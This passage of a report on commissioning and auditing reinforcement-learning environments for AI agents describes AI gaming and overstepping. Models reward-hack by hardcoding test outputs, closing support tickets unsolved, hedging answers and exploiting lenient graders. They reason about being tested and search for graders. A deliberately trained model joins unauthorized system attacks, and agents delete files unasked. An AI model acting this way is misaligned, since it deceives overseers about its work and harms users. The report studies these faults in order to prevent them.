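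Mercor later found a fault in its benchmark that complicates these results. The rubrics checked whether a correct answer appeared, so a model could raise its score by giving several answers to a question with one correct answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new grader that gives no credit for this. Training on similar rubrics could teach a model to hedge in this way, although Mercor doesn't report that its trained models did so. The trained GLM 4.7 gave final answers about three times as long as the original's, but the original often just said that it couldn't find the files. Hedging also wouldn't explain the Toolathlon result, because that benchmark checks what the model has done in the software.

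These open models also score far below the best ones. Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents, while Qwen reached 27.29% after training on an earlier version. Many similar tasks would probably be too easy to teach such a strong model much. The experiments show that about 2,000 expert tasks can improve a model with plenty left to learn, but Mercor's most important customers have stronger models.

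### Tasks made by machines

Surge and Mercor could show that experts are worth their cost by comparing expert-written tasks with machine-made ones. None of the experiments above includes this comparison. Several developers have improved their models' use of tools without hiring experts to write the tasks.

DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 environments, with 4,417 tasks in total. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for using it. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution. Once the program accepted the solution, the agent made the task harder and repeated the process, adding tools when necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

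In one of DeepSeek's tasks, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for meals and tickets on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a program can check a finished plan instantly. DeepSeek deliberately chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

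The tasks were not too easy. On a random sample of 50, the DeepSeek model used to create them succeeded on 12% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 62%. DeepSeek then trained a fine-tuned model with RL on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on two other tests of tool use, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier DeepSeek model, trained with RL only on coding and web search, showed no such improvement. This comparison, which Surge's experiment lacks, suggests that the kind of task matters, but it doesn't show whether human-written tasks of the same kind would have worked better.

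Chang and colleagues at Amazon started with 10,000 public machine-made tasks in 1,000 artificial environments. They removed tasks that neither their own model nor a stronger one ever solved, since these might be impossible. They also removed tasks that their model always or never solved. About 2,000 remained. Training on them raised the model's score from 34.95% to 42.75% on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on τ²-Bench Retail.

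That last gain, 9.8 points, is larger than the 7.4 points that GLM 4.6 gained on the same benchmark from CoreCraft. The two figures don't show which tasks were better, because the models and other conditions differed. But they undermine the argument that transfer to another simulated shop is evidence for expert-made environments. Amazon could also afford to discard four tasks in five, which would be expensive if lawyers had written them.

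*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* got clearly better results on τ²-Bench from 15,000 machine-made examples than from 5,000. But making problems harder can help more than adding more of them. In *Autodata* (2026), an AI agent rewrote scientific problems to make them harder. Training on 9,000 of the rewritten problems raised a model's score by 3.20 points, compared with 2.42 for the originals. Training on both sets together, twice as many problems, raised it by only 2.70. These differences are small, but they suggest that a machine can produce at least some of the difficulty that labs pay experts for.

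*OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that far fewer ready-made tasks exist for using browsers and desktop programs than for coding. Its developers had AI agents propose realistic tasks, remove duplicates, build the environments and graders, test the results with another model, and repair any faults. This produced sets of 343, 252 and 900 tasks for RL. By comparison, anyone can download tens of thousands of coding tasks.

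### When practice doesn't carry over

Most of these reports come from developers and vendors with a successful product to describe. Xi, Guo and colleagues studied transfer more systematically in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights separately in each of five environments, then tested each trained model in all five. The environments were a web shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world.

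The models improved far more in environments they had trained in than in ones they hadn't seen. Training in the web shop raised the larger model's score there from 28.59 to 86.50. Across all five environments, the average gain in the training environment was about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. In unseen environments, the average gains were 3.32 and 3.44 points.

Training in one environment helped more in similar environments. Practice with the search tool raised the larger model's score in the web shop to 47.07, apparently because it had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. But practice in the grid world reduced the web shop score from 28.59 to 10.25. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. A vendor whose environment gives a model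 too much help may therefore make it worse at other tasks.

These models are far smaller than GLM 4.6, and most of the environments are simple games, so a frontier model may transfer its skills more easily. The results are still a reason for caution about a vendor's own test tasks, because a gain on held-out tasks from the same environment, such as CoreCraft's 11 points, may be weak evidence that a model will do better in other software.

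Training in several environments seems to be a partial remedy. When Xi and colleagues trained the web shop model again in the crafting game, it learned the game and lost almost no performance in the web shop. Training on all five environments together also gave consistently good results. But a bad environment could still do damage. A model that had first learned the crafting game scored 38.30 in the web shop, but only 23.0 after further training in the grid world.

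So a buyer has reason to want variety across environments as well as within each one. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees added that the tasks shouldn't be too different and should draw on common skills. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much.

### What human work still adds

Direct comparisons of human and machine work have different results for different products. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers used about 3,500 prompts to train a small model to answer health questions. They varied who wrote the rubrics and what material the writer worked from. They tested the model on HealthBench, which grades answers against physicians' rubrics.

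| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with an AI grader and no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, with machine-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| RL, with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Machine-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model writing them could see a good answer, even though the test used rubrics of the same kind as the physicians', which should have given theirs an advantage. When the model couldn't see a good answer, its rubrics did worse. The most valuable human contribution may therefore have been the knowledge in the answer rather than the work of turning it into a checklist. A lab could ask a doctor for the answer and have a model write the checklist. The expert answers were much less useful as examples to imitate, so what a lab should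 buy depends partly on how it trains its models.

Experts may still improve machine-written rubrics by making them stricter. *RUBAS* (2026) compares machine-written rubrics for the safe behaviour of agents with a version that people had revised. On 200 training examples, the two versions produced broadly similar patterns of scores, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter. The researchers think people mainly corrected criteria that were too lenient or vague, but the researchers still considered the best model's rubrics good enough to use on a large scale.

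*MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that a model learned web browsing better from an AI agent's demonstrations than from people's. Two models were each trained on 2,700 demonstrations, with identical instructions. The model trained on human demonstrations scored 35.4% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, and the model trained on the agent's scored 53.0%. People explore when they don't know a website, and a model that imitates them learns their wrong turns. The agent also had the advantage of reading a text description of each page's structure. In a larger experiment, adding 28,000 human demonstrations to 106,000 machine-made ones raised the WebVoyager score only from 67.8% to 68.5%, and lowered the score on another test.

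Robotics gives the opposite result. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), robots that imitated human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for robots that imitated the same number of machine-made ones. All the machine-made demonstrations were successful. On one group of tasks, limiting the speed and rotation of the machine-made movements to human levels closed only 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap. A browsing agent can navigate a website efficiently, but the machine-made robot movements were evidently harder to learn from, for reasons the researchers only partly identified. Vendors of human demonstrations therefore have a better case in robotics than in web browsing.

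Data made without hiring new experts often still depends on earlier human work. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a collection of artificial tasks generated from just 60 tasks in an existing benchmark. DeepSeek's coding tasks came from problems that programmers had reported and fixed on GitHub. A lab that can generate many tasks from each expert task might need to buy far fewer of them. But the generated tasks can't cover a part of a profession that the originals left out, and someone who knows the profession has to notice the omission.

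DeepSeek's method also works best when a program can check the answer, and a program can't check most legal memos. If an AI agent writes both the task and its grader, it may make the same legal mistake in both, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Experts could also check the tasks that filters remove. DeepSeek and Amazon discarded tasks that their available models never solved, because they had no easy way to tell a very hard task from a broken one. Some of the discarded tasks were probably sound, and those could have taught a stronger model the most. An expert can show that such a task is possible by solving it, which is what the founder who asked for a second solution wanted. This may be the best reason for a lab to keep paying people when its model is already ahead of every model it could use as a checker. None of these experiments measures how much a frontier model gains from such tasks.

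## How faulty environments and graders damage training

Discarding tasks that no model solves removes some broken ones, but it keeps any task that a model can pass without doing the intended work. Earning a high score this way is called reward hacking. Training on such tasks wastes compute and can make the model worse. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

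The number of errors in a fixed dataset doesn't change during training. If 10 of 10,000 example answers contain an error, the model trains on those same 10 errors however it behaves, and the other 9,990 answers counteract them. In RL, the model produces its own training data by acting in the environment, so a fault can affect more of the data over time. Suppose a fault allows a shortcut that the model takes in one attempt out of 100. Training makes the shortcut more likely, so each new round of attempts contains more of it.

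The effect is strongest on hard tasks, because GRPO gives rare successes extra weight. If 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly and one passes through a shortcut, all of that extra weight goes to the shortcut. If the model can't solve a task but occasionally cheats on it, the task can look suitably hard, so a lab that selects tasks by pass rate alone will include some of those it most needs to avoid.

### Three faults and what a model learns from them

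Auriel Wright, in *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, describes three faults that she keeps finding in environments. In one example, a sales agent practises in an imitation customer database that returns records from several minutes earlier when under heavy load. The agent might move a customer to the next stage of a sale, look the customer up again and find the old stage. It then responds sensibly to the old record, perhaps by sending another introductory email, and gets a low score because the true record has changed. After enough of these attempts, the model learns to avoid the sales records and send general marketing emails whenever it is unsure.

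Every decision the agent made was reasonable given the information it had. A vendor can easily miss the fault, because running ten attempts may never load the database enough to trigger it, while a lab running thousands at once could trigger it constantly.

In Wright's coding example, the grader checks only whether the tests pass. The agent reads the tests and writes code that returns the expected outputs for the test inputs, without fixing the bug. The code breaks on the first real input, but the agent gets full marks and learns to copy answers instead of working out what is wrong.

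Suppose 2 of 16 attempts fix the bug properly, 6 copy the answers and 8 fail. The eight that pass each score 1 and get an advantage of +1, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to copying. If copying is also easier to learn, it may soon appear in nearly every attempt. Once all 16 attempts pass, training no longer favours the real fix.

Wright's customer support agent gets its reward when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". An agent that clicks "resolve" immediately scores as well as one that arranges the customer's refund, and takes fewer steps. The model learns to close tickets without solving customers' problems. Comparing database records before and after the attempt wouldn't help if the grader checked only the ticket's status.

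### Incomplete resets, silent time-outs and the 5% limit

If an environment isn't fully reset, data from one attempt carries over into the next and can affect its score. For example, if a refund from the last attempt is still in the database, the next agent may pass without issuing one, or fail because its own refund is a duplicate.

In a silent time-out, a request takes too long and the environment returns a default value instead of an error. The model learns that the action always works instantly, so it never learns to check the result and try again. Wright also warns about buttons that don't exist in the real product and about graders that round a great action and a mediocre one to the same score.

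She wants the environment to stop with an error as soon as something breaks, and the training program to leave that attempt out, because she would rather lose an attempt than train on a bad one. If the environment fails more than 5% of the time, she says, the team should repair it before blaming the model.

This limit is harder to meet on long tasks. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the attempt, an agent that makes 100 tool calls per attempt keeps its share of spoiled attempts under 5% only if fewer than about one call in 2,000 fails. The 5% figure comes from Wright's experience, not from an experiment, and it suits crashes best because a program can count them. The coding and support graders in her examples never crash, so they could misgrade every attempt while the recorded failure rate stayed at zero.

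### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors are the easier case to analyse. Suppose a grader passes a share *a* of bad attempts and fails a share *b* of good ones, whatever the attempts contain. Good attempts then score 1 − *b* on average and bad ones score *a*, so the difference between them is:

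Gap = 1 − a − b

How well a model learns depends on the gap between the share of good attempts the grader passes and the share of bad attempts it passes. A perfect grader has a gap of 1. If a grader passes 20% of bad attempts and fails 20% of good ones, the gap is 0.6, and the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. At a gap of zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to do badly. In one experiment in the review, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the training scores for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when all the scores were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were wrong, so labs can't count on a model tolerating this many errors.

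In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied grader errors that follow a pattern. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and deliberately added faults to the grader. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and eventually learned almost as much as with a correct grader. When the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, by about step 50 nearly all the models' wrong answers were close enough to pass, and the models stopped improving.

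Gupta and Joshi also tried passing any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct answers and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. Such a collapse can happen even when the grader accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because it accepts more of them as the model learns what triggers the fault. A vendor's claim that its grader is 99% accurate is therefore weak evidence that the grader is safe to train on.

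With a perfect grader on every tenth training step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step.

Some lenient graders do less harm, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a model on the same 250 programming exercises, using either about three tests per exercise or about 100. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new exercises the two versions' scores differed by only 0.20 points. About half of the programs that the weaker tests wrongly rewarded contained real bugs, but the model already made the same kinds of mistake before training, and they didn't become more common during training.

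The results probably differ because no single habit exploited all the gaps in Zhang's tests, whereas one word was enough to fool Egashira and colleagues' grader every time. Zhang's models were also very small (1 to 1.5 billion weights) and trained for only 400 steps. A frontier model might find a shortcut that these models couldn't.

### OpenAI's audits of coding tasks

Even tasks that engineers have carefully reviewed can contain many faults. In 2024, three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the public set of 500 real bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

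| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function by a name that the bug report never mentions |
| Tests check for things the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The developer fixed three bugs at once, and the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its model found hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500.

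Tests that reject good work can reward memorization as well as lower scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

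It later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review. AI review is useful for finding faults, but it seems to miss many of those that allow reward hacking.

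### Wrong fixes in training data

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether coding tasks accept wrong fixes. Rajan asked AI models to write wrong fixes for 49 SWE-bench Verified problems, then ran any that passed the tests alongside the developer's own fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong fix accepted on 22.4% of the problems, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The number of exploitable tasks found in a delivery therefore depends on the model used to look for them.

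Rajan also examined successful attempts from SWE-smith that its developers had used to train a coding agent. Of 873 attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of all attempts, to be wrong fixes. Some handled only the exact case that the test checked. No person reviewed these verdicts, and two other AI reviews produced estimates from 6.4% to 10.5%. Even the lowest estimate would mean that the agent had learned from dozens of wrong fixes.

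Even a small share of bad examples can damage training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned six models on records of attempts at tasks, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later RL, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also cheated, but their real performance only levelled off. Labs that train on successful attempts therefore need to check how those attempts succeeded.

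### Faults in machine-made environments

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found at least one fault in more than 60% of the command-line environments in a public collection. After filtering, they trained on less than 30% of the collection. On two benchmarks, RL on this subset produced improvements that were on average 106% and 30% larger than those from RL on the full collection.

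That doesn't measure the effect of faults alone, because Yao and colleagues also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice and added a penalty for getting stuck in loops. Their AI reviewer looked for faults without running the environments, so it probably made mistakes too.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, come closer to isolating the damage. They generated 500 imitation websites, including shops, banks and hospitals, and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them were possible, because links led nowhere or necessary buttons were missing. Automatic checking and repair raised the figure to 94.8%, and an agent trained on the repaired sites succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on new ones. Without the check that each task could be completed, 75.6% of tasks were possible and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. The agent was tiny, with fewer than 10 million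 weights, so a frontier model might be less affected.

### Whether models notice that a setting is artificial

An environment can work correctly and still look fake. Wright, in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, says that models notice signs of a simulation, such as nonsense email addresses or the same template in every task. They may then look up the answer online, write for the rubric instead of the customer, or make little effort. She recommends realistic documents, untidy data and tools that a professional would recognise. She bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

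*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) supports part of this. It studied part of o3's RL training that came before any safety training, and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its behaviour. On such tests, the figure rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although the training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded, and sometimes searched the environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

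More thought about grading did not clearly lead to more misbehaviour. The rate of bad actions fluctuated during training and ended close to where it began, but it was high throughout, so the result isn't very reassuring.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested realism more directly. They gave instructions, tools and code from real deployments to an AI agent that tests other models for reward hacking. Their measure of how realistic the tests looked rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Realistic settings may still be worth paying for because they teach a model to deal with real data. But the evidence that they stop cheating is weak, and repairing the grader is more likely to work.

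### When cheating spreads beyond the task

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on tasks, or reward hack, in the company's own coding environments. According to Rajan, this behaviour generalised to broader misalignment, meaning that the models also acted against their developers' intentions in other situations.

The kind of fault probably matters. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the experiment with weak tests looked like honest attempts, while Anthropic's result depends on behaviour that amounts to cheating. If that is right, a gap in the tests that lets an honest mistake through is less dangerous than one that rewards a model for deliberately copying the answers.

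Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on the o3 model during its training and found no misbehaviour. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because o3 very rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that training and so had little cheating to generalise from.

A later paper, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems without permission. The researchers deliberately trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to reward hack, then placed it in simulations of those incidents. It took part in the attack in every simulation, in one case to get hold of an answer key, while a version without the reward-hacking training never did. Ordinary tests of Hacker-Opus's behaviour gave little sign that anything was wrong, so a lab can't rely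 on finding the damage afterwards.

Anthropic reached a similar view in its own assessment of such incidents. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company now says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour. Such fixes can work without making tasks harder for honest agents. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the rate of real success unchanged.

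### An acceptance test for a delivery

A lab can catch many of these faults before training by putting each delivery through five checks.

| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An independent expert solves the task without seeing the answer | Missing files, unstated requirements, a wrong reference answer | Shortcuts that an honest expert wouldn't try |
| An empty answer fails | Graders that pass work nobody has done | Wrong answers that take some effort |
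| A correct alternative passes | Tests that insist on one wording or method | Graders that accept too much |
| A reset restores the exact starting state | Leftover files, data and settings | Stale data that appears only under load |
| A person reads the attempts | Shortcuts, silent time-outs, stale data, false resolutions | Rare faults outside the sample |

The expert should have only the instructions and tools that the model gets, and the grader should then score the expert's answer. Running the vendor's own reference answer isn't enough. *K2-Horizon* (2026) explains that if the reference and the grader contain the same mistake, the reference passes and every correct answer fails. This was the most common reason that good tasks in that project wrongly appeared unsolvable. But some unsolved tasks were sound, including one where the model divided by 1,000 in all four attempts when it should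 have multiplied. When every attempt fails, the developers now trust the result only after an independent check has put the expected answer back into the original problem.

The empty-answer check should also include lazy answers. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment for repairing faulty AI training jobs. In an early version, information attached to the tasks gave away the answers, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296. A harder version of the check removes one part of a correct answer. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE still gave full marks to a correct fix with one piece missing.

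For the correct alternative, a lab can use the expert's own solution or reword the reference answer. *Veritas* also tested the AI grader of MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark, on 500 tasks. The grader rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 of them, and on 72 it gave a different verdict when run again on the identical answer. Labs should therefore run an AI grader more than once on each answer.

A lab can check the reset by recording the starting state, running an attempt, resetting the environment and comparing everything, including files and settings as well as the database. Repeating the comparison with as many copies as the lab will use in training can also reveal stale data and time-outs. But the starting state itself may be wrong. *Gym-Anything* (2026) uses AI agents to build environments and a separate agent to inspect the starting state. The inspecting agent is told to distrust the builder's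 claims and any screenshots it can't verify.

Reading attempts takes the longest. Wright, in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, says that ten usually take her about 90 minutes. At that rate, reading one attempt for each of 1,000 tasks would take 150 hours, so most labs will have to read only a sample. She asks whether the model earned its score, and whether she could have solved the task with the same information. If she couldn't, she blames the environment. If several attempts go wrong at the same decision, she checks whether the environment left out something the model needed before looking for a gap in its training. A reader like her would notice a support agent that closes a ticket in its first step, even though all its scores were perfect.

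Using AI to repair a faulty grader can introduce new faults. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the developer's correct fix. An AI judge was little help in choosing among the rest. After a filter removed the tests that failed on the correct fix, the judge approved 42, but 16 of those did not block the wrong fix they were written to block. Running each new test on both fixes would have exposed these errors. Sonnet 5.5 could exploit more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4, so a lab that reuses tasks from an old delivery should let its newest model try to cheat on them before training.

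## How vendors' researchers find weaknesses in models

Anyone who checks the environment by reading a model's attempts will also see what the model can't do. Vendors' researchers collect these weaknesses to decide what training data to make next and to have something specific to show a lab.

### From a kind of work to an order for data

The researchers first choose a kind of work, such as customer support, and ask people who have done it to write tasks and rubrics. Narrow work, like support for a single shop, is best because its failures probably share a few causes, whereas failures from many different jobs might be unrelated.

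They then run several models on every task, many times each. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents attempt each of Mercor's 480 benchmark tasks eight times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of its attempts. It passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 11.0% all eight times. The tasks that it passed only some of the time, about 29%, suit RL. Some of the 60% that it never passed may be broken, and the rest may require examples for the model to imitate before RL. Repeated runs also reveal rare behaviour. In 36 of the 30,720 attempts, an agent deleted files without being asked to, and 21 of those attempts were by GPT-5.2.

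Next, somebody reads the trajectories, the full records of the attempts, and sets aside the failures that the environment caused. There can be many such failures. Mercor's engineers raised one model's score by about six points just by repairing its tools and harness.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the environment is at fault. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulated computer shop, where a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". The shop's database spells the brand "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Ritchie and colleagues count this as the models' failure. That seems right, because real databases are full of such spellings and the task was possible with the tools provided. Claude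 Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

The researchers then group the remaining failures by cause. Each group should be specific enough for a task writer to work from, such as "ignores the time limit in the returns policy" rather than "refunds", because a model can get a refund wrong in many ways. The vendor commissions tasks for each group, trains a model on them, and tests it again on new tasks. If the model improves mainly on the targeted failures, the diagnosis was probably correct, but if it improves a little on everything, it may just have benefited from more practice.

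### Three failures in Surge's computer shop

Mehta and colleagues tested 17 models and settings in CoreCraft. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, passed 30.8% of the tasks. They then described three failures that recurred even among the strongest models. They don't give a training task for each failure, but the descriptions are detailed enough to suggest one.

In the first, a customer had a problem with a monitor. In most attempts, GPT-5.2 searched the shop's help articles for general monitor advice and never found the right article. It did better in a few attempts, where it looked up the customer's order to identify the monitor and then searched for articles about that model. A training task could include several help articles with different remedies for similar monitors, and the rubric could accept only the remedy for the customer's model. A broad search would then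 return plausible but wrong remedies, and attempts that began with the order would score higher.

The second is the list of November orders that stopped at ten. GPT-5.2 had set the limit of ten in its own request, so it could have inferred that there might be more and searched again for orders before 18 November. To train models to do this, a vendor could generate many versions of the shop in which the true number of orders is 7, 10, 23 or 140, and have the grader check the complete list. The limit should vary too, or the model might learn to search again whenever it gets ten results, rather than whenever the number of results equals the limit.

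The third concerns the price of a PC. Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool for custom builds and added up the prices of the parts, but it didn't use the product search, which would have shown whether the shop sold the same machine ready-made for less. The training task could be to find the lowest price, with the ready-made machine cheaper in about half of the versions and the custom build cheaper in the rest. If the ready-made machine were always cheaper, the model could learn not to check the price of the custom build.

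Mehta and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred, so a lab can't tell from the paper which one to pay to fix first. They also didn't test these three diagnoses. They trained GLM 4.6 on a random selection of tasks, and when they compared its attempts before and after training, they found other improvements: it carried out long sequences of steps in the right order, applied date limits correctly and wrote clearer replies. They don't report whether it still treated ten results as a full list.

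### A hierarchy of five abilities

Ritchie and colleagues had used CoreCraft for an earlier, broader failure analysis. They ran models from seven developers on 150 tasks, and expert evaluators sorted the failed attempts by cause. They derived five levels of ability from this analysis.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Asked about customers in the gold loyalty tier, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
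| 2. Planning | Asked who had ordered a recalled product, two models put its name in the field for its ID instead of looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Three models gave up when the search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing |
| 4. Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Told that it was September 2025, Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024 and presented them as 2025 orders |
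| 5. Common sense | GPT-5 didn't classify a refund request as a return, although the customer had written that the package had arrived |

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, and stronger ones at the last two. This may be partly because early failures keep models from reaching later steps. For example, a model that types "gold" into the wrong field never reaches the point where common sense would help, so its attempts provide little evidence about its common sense. Ritchie and colleagues warn that the levels overlap and that models don't master them strictly in order. They leave counting the failures at each level to future work.

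The levels are meant to help choose a remedy. A model that fails at tool use may need more examples of correct tool calls, which are easy to make. Ritchie and colleagues say it is an open question whether a lab can train common sense directly or has to wait for it to emerge from larger and more varied training. So the hierarchy helps least with the strongest models, which are the ones that vendors' biggest customers want to improve. For a task writer, a specific description such as "reads 'the package showed up' as proof of delivery" is probably more useful than "lacks common sense".

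### What a total score hides

Models with similar total scores can have different weaknesses. Cai built a finance test from three long tasks: reconciling a company's recurring revenue, writing a valuation memo for a leveraged buyout (a purchase funded mostly by debt), and proposing a trade that bets on one share and against another. Programs check some of the work and an AI judge grades the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at method and Opus 4.8 at arithmetic.

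The test is private, and Cai hasn't given the scoring scale, the exact model versions, the number of runs or the judge's settings, so nobody else can reproduce the result. The opposite weaknesses could be chance if he ran each model only a few times. If they are real, the two models need different training. On a hypothetical scale with 50 points for method and 50 for arithmetic, GPT-5.5 might score 27 + 45 = 72 and Opus 4.8 might score 42 + 28 = 70. A vendor who saw only the totals might offer the same calculation exercises for both models, and GPT-5.5 would gain little from them.

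Mercor's public results contain a similar case. In Vidgen and colleagues' first tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same overall, at 18.3% and 18.4%. But GPT-5 passed more of the banking tasks (27.3% against 18.8%), and Gemini 3 Pro passed more of the legal ones (23.9% against 15.3%). Outsiders can check these figures because Mercor released the tasks, rubrics and files.

A model's working habits can be even more informative than the subjects it struggles with. When Mercor revised the benchmark in September 2026, it left some of the information needed for a task in the simulated company's emails and documents, as a real company would. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the company's communications in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. But when Kimi K3 did search, its results on the same tasks improved more than any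 other model's. This suggests that a lab training Kimi K3 could help it by having it practice looking for instructions, which would probably be cheaper than more training in corporate law.

General benchmark indexes can also hide differences between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

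### Two public benchmarks from vendors

Vendors also publish their own tests. Mercor made APEX-Agents, and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

| | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out invented projects for 5 to 10 days, then wrote tasks about them | Researchers collected finished projects, mostly from freelancers |
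| Number of tasks | 480 at first, 240 since September 2026 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | Just under 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | An AI judge checks each criterion, and the answer must meet all of them | Three people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work |
| First top score | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Newest top score | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

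The newest APEX-Agents score is in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and part of the rise since January is due to changes in the test. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor then noticed that some models were hedging their answers and took down their scores. This probably explains why Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a new leader with only 43.5%. The September revision has clearer tasks and a stricter judge, and Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

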